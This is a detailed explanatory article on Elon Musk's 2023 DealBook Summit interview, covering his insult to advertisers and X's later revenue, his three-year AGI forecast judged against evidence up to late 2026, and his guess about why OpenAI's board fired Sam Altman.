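# Elon Musk's 2023 DealBook Summit interview on AGI and OpenAI

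## The interview and the advertiser outburst

On 29 November 2023, New York Times columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Elon Musk live in New York for about 90 minutes. The interview closed the DealBook Summit, the newspaper's annual conference for business leaders and politicians. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owned the social network X (formerly Twitter), and had founded an AI company, xAI, earlier that year. People mostly remember the interview for his obscene insult to companies that had stopped advertising on X. About 15 minutes of the interview covered artificial intelligence. Musk predicted when AI would overtake the smartest human, guessed at the cause of a leadership crisis at the AI company OpenAI, and called AI more dangerous than nuclear bombs.

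### The post and the apology

Two weeks earlier, Musk had replied to a post on X, calling it "the actual truth". The post accused Jews of promoting "dialectical hatred against whites", as Meyer (2023) reported in *Elon Musk admits X is on death row*, a Fortune newsletter. The White House and Jewish groups condemned Musk's reply, and advertisers began to leave X. On the Monday before the summit, Musk visited Israel and met its prime minister and president. Some people called Sorkin to ask whether he should give Musk a stage.

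Sorkin began with the post. The time codes in Rev's full transcript, *DealBook Summit 2023 Elon Musk Interview*, place Musk's first apology about nine minutes in. Musk said he should not have replied to that person, or should have explained himself at greater length, and that he had "handed a loaded gun" to people who hate him and arguably to antisemites. He added, "For that, I'm quite sorry." He denied that the Israel trip was an apology tour, saying he had planned it before the row, and showed the audience a "bring them home" tag that a hostage's parents had given him.

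Musk later called the post perhaps "literally the worst and dumbest" of some 30,000 he had written. In between, he defended what he had meant by it, arguing that Jewish donors had funded groups that support persecuted people in general, and that some of the people those groups supported wanted Jews dead. Meyer took this as an attempt to justify the post right after apologizing for it. It is hard to read the explanation otherwise, since it kept the idea that Jewish money had funded a hostile movement and changed only the motive.

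### The outburst

The insult came between the two apologies, about 11 minutes in. Sorkin had mentioned that advertisers were leaving and that Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive, had spoken at the summit that day. Iger had told the audience that association with Musk and X was "not a positive" for Disney, according to The New York Times' *Musk's Bombshell Warning to Advertisers, and Other Summit Highlights* (2023). Musk cut in and said he hoped the advertisers would stop. Sorkin asked what he meant. Musk said that if anyone was going to "blackmail me with advertising, blackmail me with money," his answer was "go fuck yourself." He repeated the insult, asked whether that was clear, and added, "Hey, Bob, if you're in the audience."

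Sorkin turned to the economics, pointing out that Linda Yaccarino, whom Musk had hired as X's chief executive to win advertisers back, was in the room and still had advertising to sell. Musk agreed, then predicted that the boycott was "going to kill the company" and said the whole world would know who had done it, because X would document it "in great detail". Sorkin objected that the advertisers would blame Musk's own words. Musk said both sides would make their case and "the judge is the public".

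Sorkin pointed out that Musk was rich enough to keep X going for a very long time, and asked whether he would do so with no advertising at all. Musk did not say, and repeated that if the company failed, the boycott would be the cause. Yaccarino was more conciliatory afterwards, calling the interview "candid" and telling advertisers that X's users were there to welcome them.

### What became of the forecast

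X is still running three years later, so the forecast was wrong as Musk put it, but the advertising business did suffer. X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, the first full year after the interview, and SpaceX's stock-market filing attributed this to a "loss of advertising partners", as reported in Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. According to Social Media Today, X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025, less than half of what Twitter sold in 2022, when advertising made up about 90% of its $4.4 billion revenue.

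X's advertising revenue has continued to fall. It was $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of the $1.076 billion from Twitter's last quarter as a public company, according to MediaPost's *Expletive Not Deleted* (2026). MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) reports that this was up from the previous quarter but down $83 million from a year earlier. The quarterly rise means little, because advertisers usually spend least in the first quarter.

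It is harder to say how much of this the November 2023 boycott caused. Comparisons with 2022 include the effects of everything Musk did after buying Twitter that October, including cutting its protections for advertisers, and revenue was already falling before he insulted advertisers. The $595 million drop in 2024 comes closest to measuring the boycott's effect, but it combines losses from companies that left over the post, over the insult and for other reasons.

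In 2024, X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, alleging that they had organized an illegal boycott through the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a program meant to keep ads away from harmful content. Federal judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed the case on 26 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026).

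Under US competition law, X had to show that it was harmed by a loss of competition, not just that it lost money. It had not shown this even if its revenue fell or it had to cut its prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). TechSpot reported that a measurable benefit to rival social networks might have counted, but X showed none. Boyle dismissed the case "with prejudice", which bars X from filing the same claims again. The decision is a clear legal defeat for Musk, but it does not settle his factual claim about a coordinated boycott. Boyle did not have to decide whether the advertisers had acted together, because the allegations would have failed even if true, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*.

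In August 2026, X asked a court to revive its claims against 10 advertisers, calling the boycott "unusually brazen", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). MediaPost reported that the federation had already settled by agreeing never to organize such an alliance again.

X is no longer a separate company that could go bankrupt on its own. Musk merged it into xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, places X in the company's AI segment, with the Grok chatbot and the data centers that train it. That segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX could afford the loss, which it said had grown mainly because of spending on computing, facilities and staff.

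By the third quarter of 2026, the segment's revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion, and SpaceX posted its first operating profit as a public company (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The growth came from leasing out computing power, from Grok, from buying the coding company Cursor, and from reported deals with Anthropic and Google. X's advertising had earned $367 million a quarter earlier, about 5% of the segment's $7.6 billion. X survived the loss of advertisers because Musk had other money, as Sorkin's question about his resources had suggested, and later because AI brought in revenue.

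### How the 90 minutes divide

The table follows the time codes in Rev's transcript, rounded to the minute.

| Time | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:11 | The post, the first apology, Israel |
| 0:11–0:14 | The insult to advertisers and the forecast |
| 0:14–0:24 | Disney, the second apology, hateful posts on X |
| 0:24–0:34 | Musk's state of mind, his childhood, why he wants to settle space |
| 0:34–0:45 | Confidence, the Starlink satellite network, regulators, China |
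| 0:45–0:50 | OpenAI's history and the firing of its chief executive |
| 0:50–0:54 | AI as a "magic genie", the three-year prediction |
| 0:54–0:58 | X's data, copyright and the training of AI |
| 0:58–1:02 | The danger of AI, regulation |
| 1:02–1:15 | TikTok, US politics, free speech |
| 1:15–1:20 | Electric cars and trade unions |
| 1:20–1:33 | Phone use, Neuralink's brain implants, self-driving cars |

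The discussion of AI therefore took about 15 minutes, or 17 including Musk's closing defense of his record with regulators. The insult and the forecast together took less than three minutes.

Press coverage reversed those proportions. The New York Times put the advertisers in its headline and listed AI fourth among five highlights, after Tesla's cars and Musk's philosophy of life. Sorkin did urge readers to watch the whole conversation because it covered so much more. Meyer's newsletter the next morning covered the advertisers, the post and Musk's description of his mind as a "wild storm", but left out his remarks on AI. It then discussed OpenAI through a different interview.

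Rev's transcript contains errors, so quotations from the AI part need care. The transcript gives "a 5123" where Musk called OpenAI a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. It gives "CSP file" where he described an AI model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as a CSV file, a plain list of values separated by commas. It also gives "Sonic" where he was talking about Starlink.

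Another discrepancy affects the meaning slightly. In Rev's version Musk worries about a dangerous element of AI that OpenAI has "created", Sorkin offers the word "discovered", and Musk says yes. The New York Times puts "discovered" in Musk's own sentence. Either way he accepted the word, and a moment later he said that a discovery would be his guess. (The newspaper also has "Hi, Bob" for "Hey, Bob", which matters to nobody except perhaps Iger.)

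### AGI and the crisis at OpenAI

Sorkin asked Musk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, rather than in a single task such as chess. There is no agreed test for it, and definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. The New York Times explained AGI as problem-solving like that of the human brain. SpaceX's prospectus describes a state in which "human cognitive capabilities can be replicated and scaled at machine speeds". Musk did not define the term on stage but answered with his own standard, AI "smarter than the smartest human", which is much higher than matching an ordinary person.

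The other background that the audience had in mind was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which Musk had helped to found in 2015. Sam Altman, another cofounder, was its chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, also a cofounder, was its chief scientist and sat on its board. He is a leading expert in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and Musk had recruited him in a contest with Google, as Mollman (2023) recounted in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*. Twelve days before the interview the board had fired Altman. By the evening of the 29th the public knew roughly this much:

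- **16–17 November.** Sutskever texted Altman on the Thursday evening to arrange a call for noon on Friday. On that call, with every director present except the chairman, Greg Brockman, he told Altman that the board was firing him. OpenAI announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board and gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he said he would quit.
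- **18 November.** Press reports, citing unnamed people, spoke of a dispute between Altman and Sutskever over safety and the pace of selling AI products.
- **19–20 November.** The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed the staff letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.
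- **21–22 November.** OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a largely new board.
- **29 November.** OpenAI formally confirmed Altman as chief executive and named the new board, with a nonvoting observer's seat for Microsoft.

The confirmation carries the same date as Musk's interview, and Meyer called the rehiring "now official" the next morning. Neither Musk nor Sorkin mentioned it on stage. They talked about the firing, about which little was still publicly known. Altman repeatedly declined to discuss what had led to the firing when The Verge interviewed him as he returned, and the board had given no official reason beyond its one phrase about candor.

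## The prediction that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years

About 53 minutes into the interview, Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things happen, then asked how soon AGI would arrive. Musk asked whether he meant "smarter than the smartest human at anything", and Sorkin said yes. Musk replied that AI might not yet outdo all humans working with their computers, which he called "a higher bar". But he predicted that AI could write as good a novel as J.K. Rowling, "or discover new physics, or invent new technology", in less than three years, which meant before 29 November 2026.

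### An easy test and a hard one

If Musk's examples are alternatives, AI needed to manage only one, so an AI that invented a better battery would pass even if it wrote badly. However, "or" after "can" often covers everything on a list. For example, a restaurant that can seat you inside or outside has room in both places. On this reading, AI had to manage the novel, the physics and the technology. The standard Sorkin agreed to, "at anything", is harder to meet than all the examples together, because AI fails it if the best person is still better in a single field.

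Rev's transcript leaves it unclear whether Musk meant his examples to illustrate the general bar, because he broke off and restarted just before giving them, where he would have connected the two. He probably meant them as illustrations, since he picked things that only exceptional people do, and most of his later forecasts also use a general bar.

### How the date moved

Musk had previously predicted later dates. In 2017, he responded to a study's forecast that AI would outperform people at everything by 2060 by saying it would happen around 2030 to 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). In 2022, he told Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely be here by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). The table lists his main forecasts from the interview onward.

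| When he spoke | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Be smarter than the smartest human at anything | 29 November 2026 |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025, or 2026 |
| April 2024 | Exceed all humans | Within five years |
| July 2025 | Discover useful new technologies (Grok) | End of 2026 |
| July 2025 | Discover new physics (Grok) | Perhaps 2026, "almost certainly" by mid-2027 |
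| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | Exceed the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | "Beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |

Musk's predicted date for AI that surpasses any one person moved earlier and then later. In April 2024 he brought it forward by most of a year, provided there was enough electricity and hardware, The Irish Times reported. At Davos in January 2026 he said that such AI might arrive by the end of that year and would come "no later than next year", according to NDTV. He had in effect given up the 2025 date. Mehta describes Musk's timeline as shrinking, which is right for 2017 to 2024 but not for the next two years.

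Musk has continued to predict that AI will surpass humanity as a whole in about five years. He said five years in April 2024, four or five in January 2026, and about five in a July 2026 interview with The Economist (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). Over that period, the predicted year moved from 2029 to 2031.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI forecasts, compared the statements of April 2024 and August 2026. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Musk had "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. That is mostly fair, though what Musk was predicting also changed. The August 2026 version covers every digital task but excludes anything that "requires shaping atoms", so an AI could meet it without being able to cook or fix a pipe. The phrase "at anything", taken literally, has no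 such exception.

Musk's own statements count against his DealBook forecast if it is read strictly, as meaning that AI would beat people in every field within three years. Two months before the three years ended, he predicted that AI would reach that level by the end of 2027 or in 2028.

### Marcus's offers to bet

Marcus has offered Musk a bet on his dates three times. The first, in 2022, was $100,000 against AGI by 2029. AI would have to pass at least three of five tests:

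- explain what is going on in a film, including the characters' motives
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Musk did not respond.

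After the April 2024 forecast, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that AI would not surpass the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, and that The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet but got no reply. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million over the August 2026 forecast and again got no answer.

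Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because the sums were trivial to him and losing would have been embarrassing. But the bets would have required him to agree on a test in advance. The DealBook forecast had no such test, so people can still argue about whether it came true.

### Jensen Huang at the same summit

Sorkin also asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about AGI that day. Huang defined AGI as software that could complete tests of basic intelligence at a level "fairly competitive" with a normal person, and expected it within five years, by November 2028, according to Business Insider India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023). His timeline was longer than Musk's, even though his standard was much lower. Huang said AI still lacked the multi-step reasoning that people are good at.

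The New York Times' summary of the summit reported instead that Huang thought AGI was at least a decade away. This looks like a mistake, because when Sorkin asked whether AGI would come within ten years, Huang said yes, depending on the definition. Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* reports that he said the same day that the United States would need 10 to 20 years to free its chip supply from China. The Times may have confused the two timelines.

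In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. He has an interest in saying so, because he sells the chips that AI runs on. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that recent research papers disagreed and proposed new ways to measure AGI. But Huang has a reasonable case by the definition he gave in 2023, and his forecast has held up better than Musk's because it predicted a much lower level of ability.

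### A novel as good as J.K. Rowling's

The blind test most relevant to Musk's first example is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree competed with AI models to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written which. The readers were the MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and college-educated members of the public.

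The result depended on how the researchers prepared the AI. When they gave it only instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, and a ratio below 1 favors the human. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. After that, the experts preferred its writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style.

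This is good evidence that AI can match trained writers over a page, but much weaker evidence that it can match them over a novel. Rowling's success owes a lot to plot and to characters whom readers follow through seven books, neither of which fits into 450 words. The study argues that human novelists also work piece by piece, and that a person could steer an AI through a long book by assembling short passages. That may be true, but the person would then be supplying much of what makes it a novel. The fine-tuned models were also imitating existing authors, while Rowling had to come up with Harry Potter.

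Many AI-written novels are on sale. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that the romance novelist Coral Hart says she has written 370 books with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. Her output shows how fast AI can produce a novel that people will buy, but it isn't evidence about quality, particularly as Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Kindle store's algorithm favors authors who publish at least monthly.

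A French literary dispute might be better evidence. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), by the Haitian-born poet Thélyson Orélien, sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks. In September 2026 it won the Prix du Roman Fnac, which is judged by 400 booksellers and 400 members of the Fnac retail chain, according to the opinion piece *Did AI write the French book of the year?* (Thomas, 2026). On the day of the award, an anonymous X account posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which classed the text as almost entirely AI-written.

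The organizers of the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, then dropped the book from their long list, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). The German publisher Rowohlt later canceled its edition, citing undisclosed use of AI.

Orélien denies using AI and says he drafted the novel in 2019. His French publisher, Grasset, also rejects the accusation. The detector, Pangram, makes mistakes, and one essay argued that it had reacted to Orélien's creolized French. But when a blogger ran 20 of Orélien's texts from 2010 to 2017 through it, it classed 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI.

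If AI wrote the book, it passed an accidental blind test by 800 judges and several newspapers, but if Orélien is telling the truth, the case is irrelevant to Musk's forecast. A detector's score cannot establish which is true, so the novel example remains unproven. In September 2026, Marcus still listed writing prize-worthy novels among the things that the smartest people can do and machines cannot.

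### New physics and new technology

When Musk launched xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it "better than PhD level in every subject" but conceded that it had "not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). Israel Hayom (2025) reported that he would be "shocked" if Grok had not discovered new technologies by the end of 2026. He allowed until mid-2027 for new physics, more than half a year past the limit he gave at DealBook.

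A physics result from OpenAI came sooner. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and colleagues, concerns gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists had generally assumed that gluons could not interact in one particular way. The authors worked out the simplest cases by hand, up to six gluons, and got very complicated expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of GPT-5.2 then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the authors checked it.

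Whether this counts depends on what "discover new physics" means. The AI found something that physicists did not know, which is what most theoretical physicists do when their research succeeds. But people chose the problem, and the formula follows from a theory that has been established for decades. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded Google DeepMind, has proposed a far harder test, in which an AI trained only on what was known in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. The gluon formula falls far short of that. It fits Musk's example in a modest sense, but he probably meant something grander, since he set the example beside Rowling.

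The case for technology is stronger. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, an automatic scorer rates them, and the models revise the best ones. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method mathematicians had used since 1969. It also produced a rule that Google uses to schedule work in its data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google's engineers chose the problems and defined what counted as a good answer, but the AI came up with the methods.

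The forecast came true on its easiest reading, about 18 months before the deadline. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some contribution by AI to new technology was hardly in doubt when Musk spoke. Huang told Sorkin the same day that AI had already helped to design Nvidia's H100 chips. If AI had to manage all of Musk's examples, the forecast has not been shown to be true, because AI has not been shown to write the kind of novel he described.

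### Smarter than the smartest human at anything

AI has come closest to the hard bar in mathematics. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof does not support Musk's second example, which concerns physics, but it shows AI contributing to something no person had managed, in a field where exceptional intelligence matters a great deal.

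ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, measures whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar environments function. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The improvement was remarkably fast, but because people can also solve every environment, a perfect score doesn't show whether an AI is smarter than the smartest human.

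*TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, comes closer to Musk's comparison because it measures AI against the best of a group of experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited specialists chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Many people had expected deciding what to try next to remain a human skill for longer. However, the comparison covered only 24 specialists and tasks whose results could be scored.

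In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence on Musk's examples largely fits. A computer can check a proof or time an algorithm, and AI has done very well at both. Nobody can check a novel that way, and the evidence on AI's fiction covers only pieces of up to 450 words. *TasteVal* suggests that the chasm is narrower in some kinds of open-ended work, but AI can't meet the hard bar unless the chasm closes completely.

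Marcus thought the remaining gap was much larger, writing in September 2026 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set in 2024. According to his *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the challenges come from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which judges will decide whether each task is feasible by the end of 2027 with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. His count deserves some caution because he was assessing his own opponent's progress and wrote before the Riemann proof. But the hard reading requires AI to surpass the smartest human in every field, so a single exception would be enough to refute it.

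The forecast fails on that reading, and the people building the most capable systems would probably agree. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis still expected AGI in two to three years, defining it as the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November, four days before Musk's deadline, Shane Legg, another cofounder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Both men were forecasting something less capable than an AI that beats the smartest human at anything, and they still placed it in the future.

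## Musk's account of OpenAI and of Altman's firing

Sorkin asked Musk what he made of the previous two weeks at OpenAI, a few minutes before asking him when AGI would arrive. Musk gave a short history of the company and guessed that OpenAI fired Altman because it had discovered something dangerous.

### From Sutskever's conscience to a dangerous discovery

Musk inferred from Sutskever's character that the reason for Altman's firing must have been serious. In Rev's transcript, he says Sutskever has "a strong moral compass" and "really sweats it" over what is right. Musk thought such a man would not try to remove a chief executive over something trivial. He went further, saying he was worried about some dangerous element of AI at the company.

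Musk acknowledged that he knew little about why the board had fired Altman. He said Sutskever would not talk to him, and that he had asked many people without finding anyone who knew the reason. He argued that the public should hear the reason if it was serious, and that the board should resign if it was not. By then, the deal for Altman's return had removed every director who voted for the firing except Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora.

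Musk said he had "mixed feelings" about Altman, because "the ring of power can corrupt" and Altman had the ring. The reference to *The Lord of the Rings* suggested a different explanation for the firing, that the directors no longer trusted how Altman used his position. Musk did not pursue this explanation, but it was closer to what later came out than his own guess was.

The weak step in Musk's reasoning is from "serious" to "dangerous discovery". A conscientious person might also fire someone for lying, though an outsider could naturally imagine an alarming result because Sutskever ran research at an AI company. Public evidence also counted against the guess. On 18 November Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices and blamed a breakdown in communication. Two days later Shear, the interim chief executive,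 wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Musk did not mention either statement, though he had some grounds to discount them, as Lightcap wanted Altman back and Shear had only just arrived.

### Q*

A news story made the guess seem plausible at the time. On 22 November, a week before the interview, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its unnamed sources linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve grade-school mathematics problems.

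This was a more significant achievement than it sounds, because language models of the time wrote fluently but often failed at problems with a single right answer. Some researchers thought that a model that could reliably do simple mathematics might, with more computing power, learn to reason about much else. Altman had fed the speculation himself the day before he was fired, when he told a conference that he had recently been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward".

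Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge soon reported, citing one unnamed person, that the board had never received it and that research progress had played no part in the firing. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* in the interview it published on 29 November, he called the story an "unfortunate leak". He came close to confirming that the project existed but did not say what it had found.

Q* turned out to be early work on what people now call reasoning models. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September 2024 the company released the result as o1. Through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, o1 learned to write out a long series of steps before replying. It solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Other developers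 adopted the method within months.

OpenAI probably had made an important discovery by November 2023, and Musk deserves some credit for taking the possibility seriously. It is less clear that the discovery was dangerous in the sense he meant. OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" risk on its own scale, partly because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and OpenAI's policy allowed release at that level. We can't tell from the discovery's importance or its risk whether Q* had anything to do with the firing.

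### What the directors said

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of the four directors who fired Altman. When she left the board at the end of November 2023, she wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work.

She said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. After she published a research paper that he disliked, she said, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. In her account, safety was one of the subjects on which the directors felt they could not rely on Altman's word.

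OpenAI's new board had meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the decision to fire him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary is not the best evidence of whether Altman deserved to be fired, because OpenAI commissioned and published it after reinstating him. It is more persuasive about Musk's guess, because Toner, who had every reason to dispute the review, agreed that the board had not acted to slow the technology.

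Altman conceded little. On the day the summary came out, he apologized for how he had handled a director he had thought was harming OpenAI, and said he should have shown "more grace and care". When Toner's podcast came out, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she was revisiting the matter and pointed to the review.

### The Sutskever memo

Musk had said the world should know why Sutskever wanted Altman gone. Much of the answer became public because Musk sued OpenAI. On 1 October 2025 his lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Sutskever under oath, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces extracts from that session.

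Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. He had already been discussing Altman with them, and one, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

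Ilya Sutskever sent his memo criticizing Altman as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer, and so did many of the stories. For example, Sutskever wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never checked with Lightcap. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to several other people named in the memo, and he had not. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had fully believed Murati.

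The part of the memo closest to Musk's worry was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced 11 days before the firing, had to go before the deployment safety board. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up the board to review models before release. According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, Altman said the company's lawyers had decided that the review was unnecessary, but when Murati asked Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer concerned, he said he had given no such advice. Sutskever put this in the memo under a heading about lying to Murati.

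Under questioning, Sutskever could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His answers weaken the memo as proof of what Altman did. They matter much less to Musk's question of why Sutskever acted, because someone can act on an accusation whether or not it is true. Even if accurate, the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was that Altman had misled a colleague about the paperwork for an ordinary product.

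The extracts contain nothing about Q* or any other discovery. They cover only 27 of at least 353 pages, so the silence alone proves little. Three of Sutskever's answers are stronger evidence:

- He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. That takes his doubts back to November 2022 or earlier, well before the supposed breakthrough.
- He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. This explains why the firing came when it did without any help from a discovery.
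- After the firing, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

The last of these is the most telling, because if Sutskever had believed that OpenAI had something that threatened humanity, he would have been in just the kind of extreme circumstance he described.

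When he testified, Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both might have discouraged him from revealing an alarming secret. But they would also have discouraged him from standing by the charge that Altman habitually lied, yet he stood by it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he testified in person on 11 May 2026, at a trial where witnesses called Altman dishonest.

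Musk was therefore right that Sutskever had acted for a reason he considered serious, and right to want it made public, but the evidence is strongly against the reason Musk guessed. Musk also allowed only for a serious reason or a trivial one. The evidence shows that the directors had a serious reason but had prepared their case badly. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

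### How Musk told the company's history

Musk said he wanted OpenAI, which he and others founded in 2015, to be a counterweight to Google. At the time, he said, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had two-thirds of the world's AI talent and practically unlimited money. He gave no basis for the two-thirds figure.

Musk had been a close friend of Larry Page, Google's cofounder, and used to stay at Page's house, where they argued late into the night about AI safety. Musk decided that Page did not care about it when Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard one of these arguments at a party, described the same accusation in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk is not the only source for it. Musk told Sorkin that the friendship ended when he recruited Sutskever.

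Musk said he had named OpenAI after open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 2023 the company kept its best models secret, and he suggested renaming it "super closed source for maximum profit AI". The company had gone from a charity to a for-profit corporation worth $90 billion. "I don't know how you go from here to there," he said, and asked whether the change was legal.

The change was real, but Musk left out his own part in it. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to him and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024. Musk also did not mention that he had taken part in talks about a for-profit company in 2017, before he left OpenAI.

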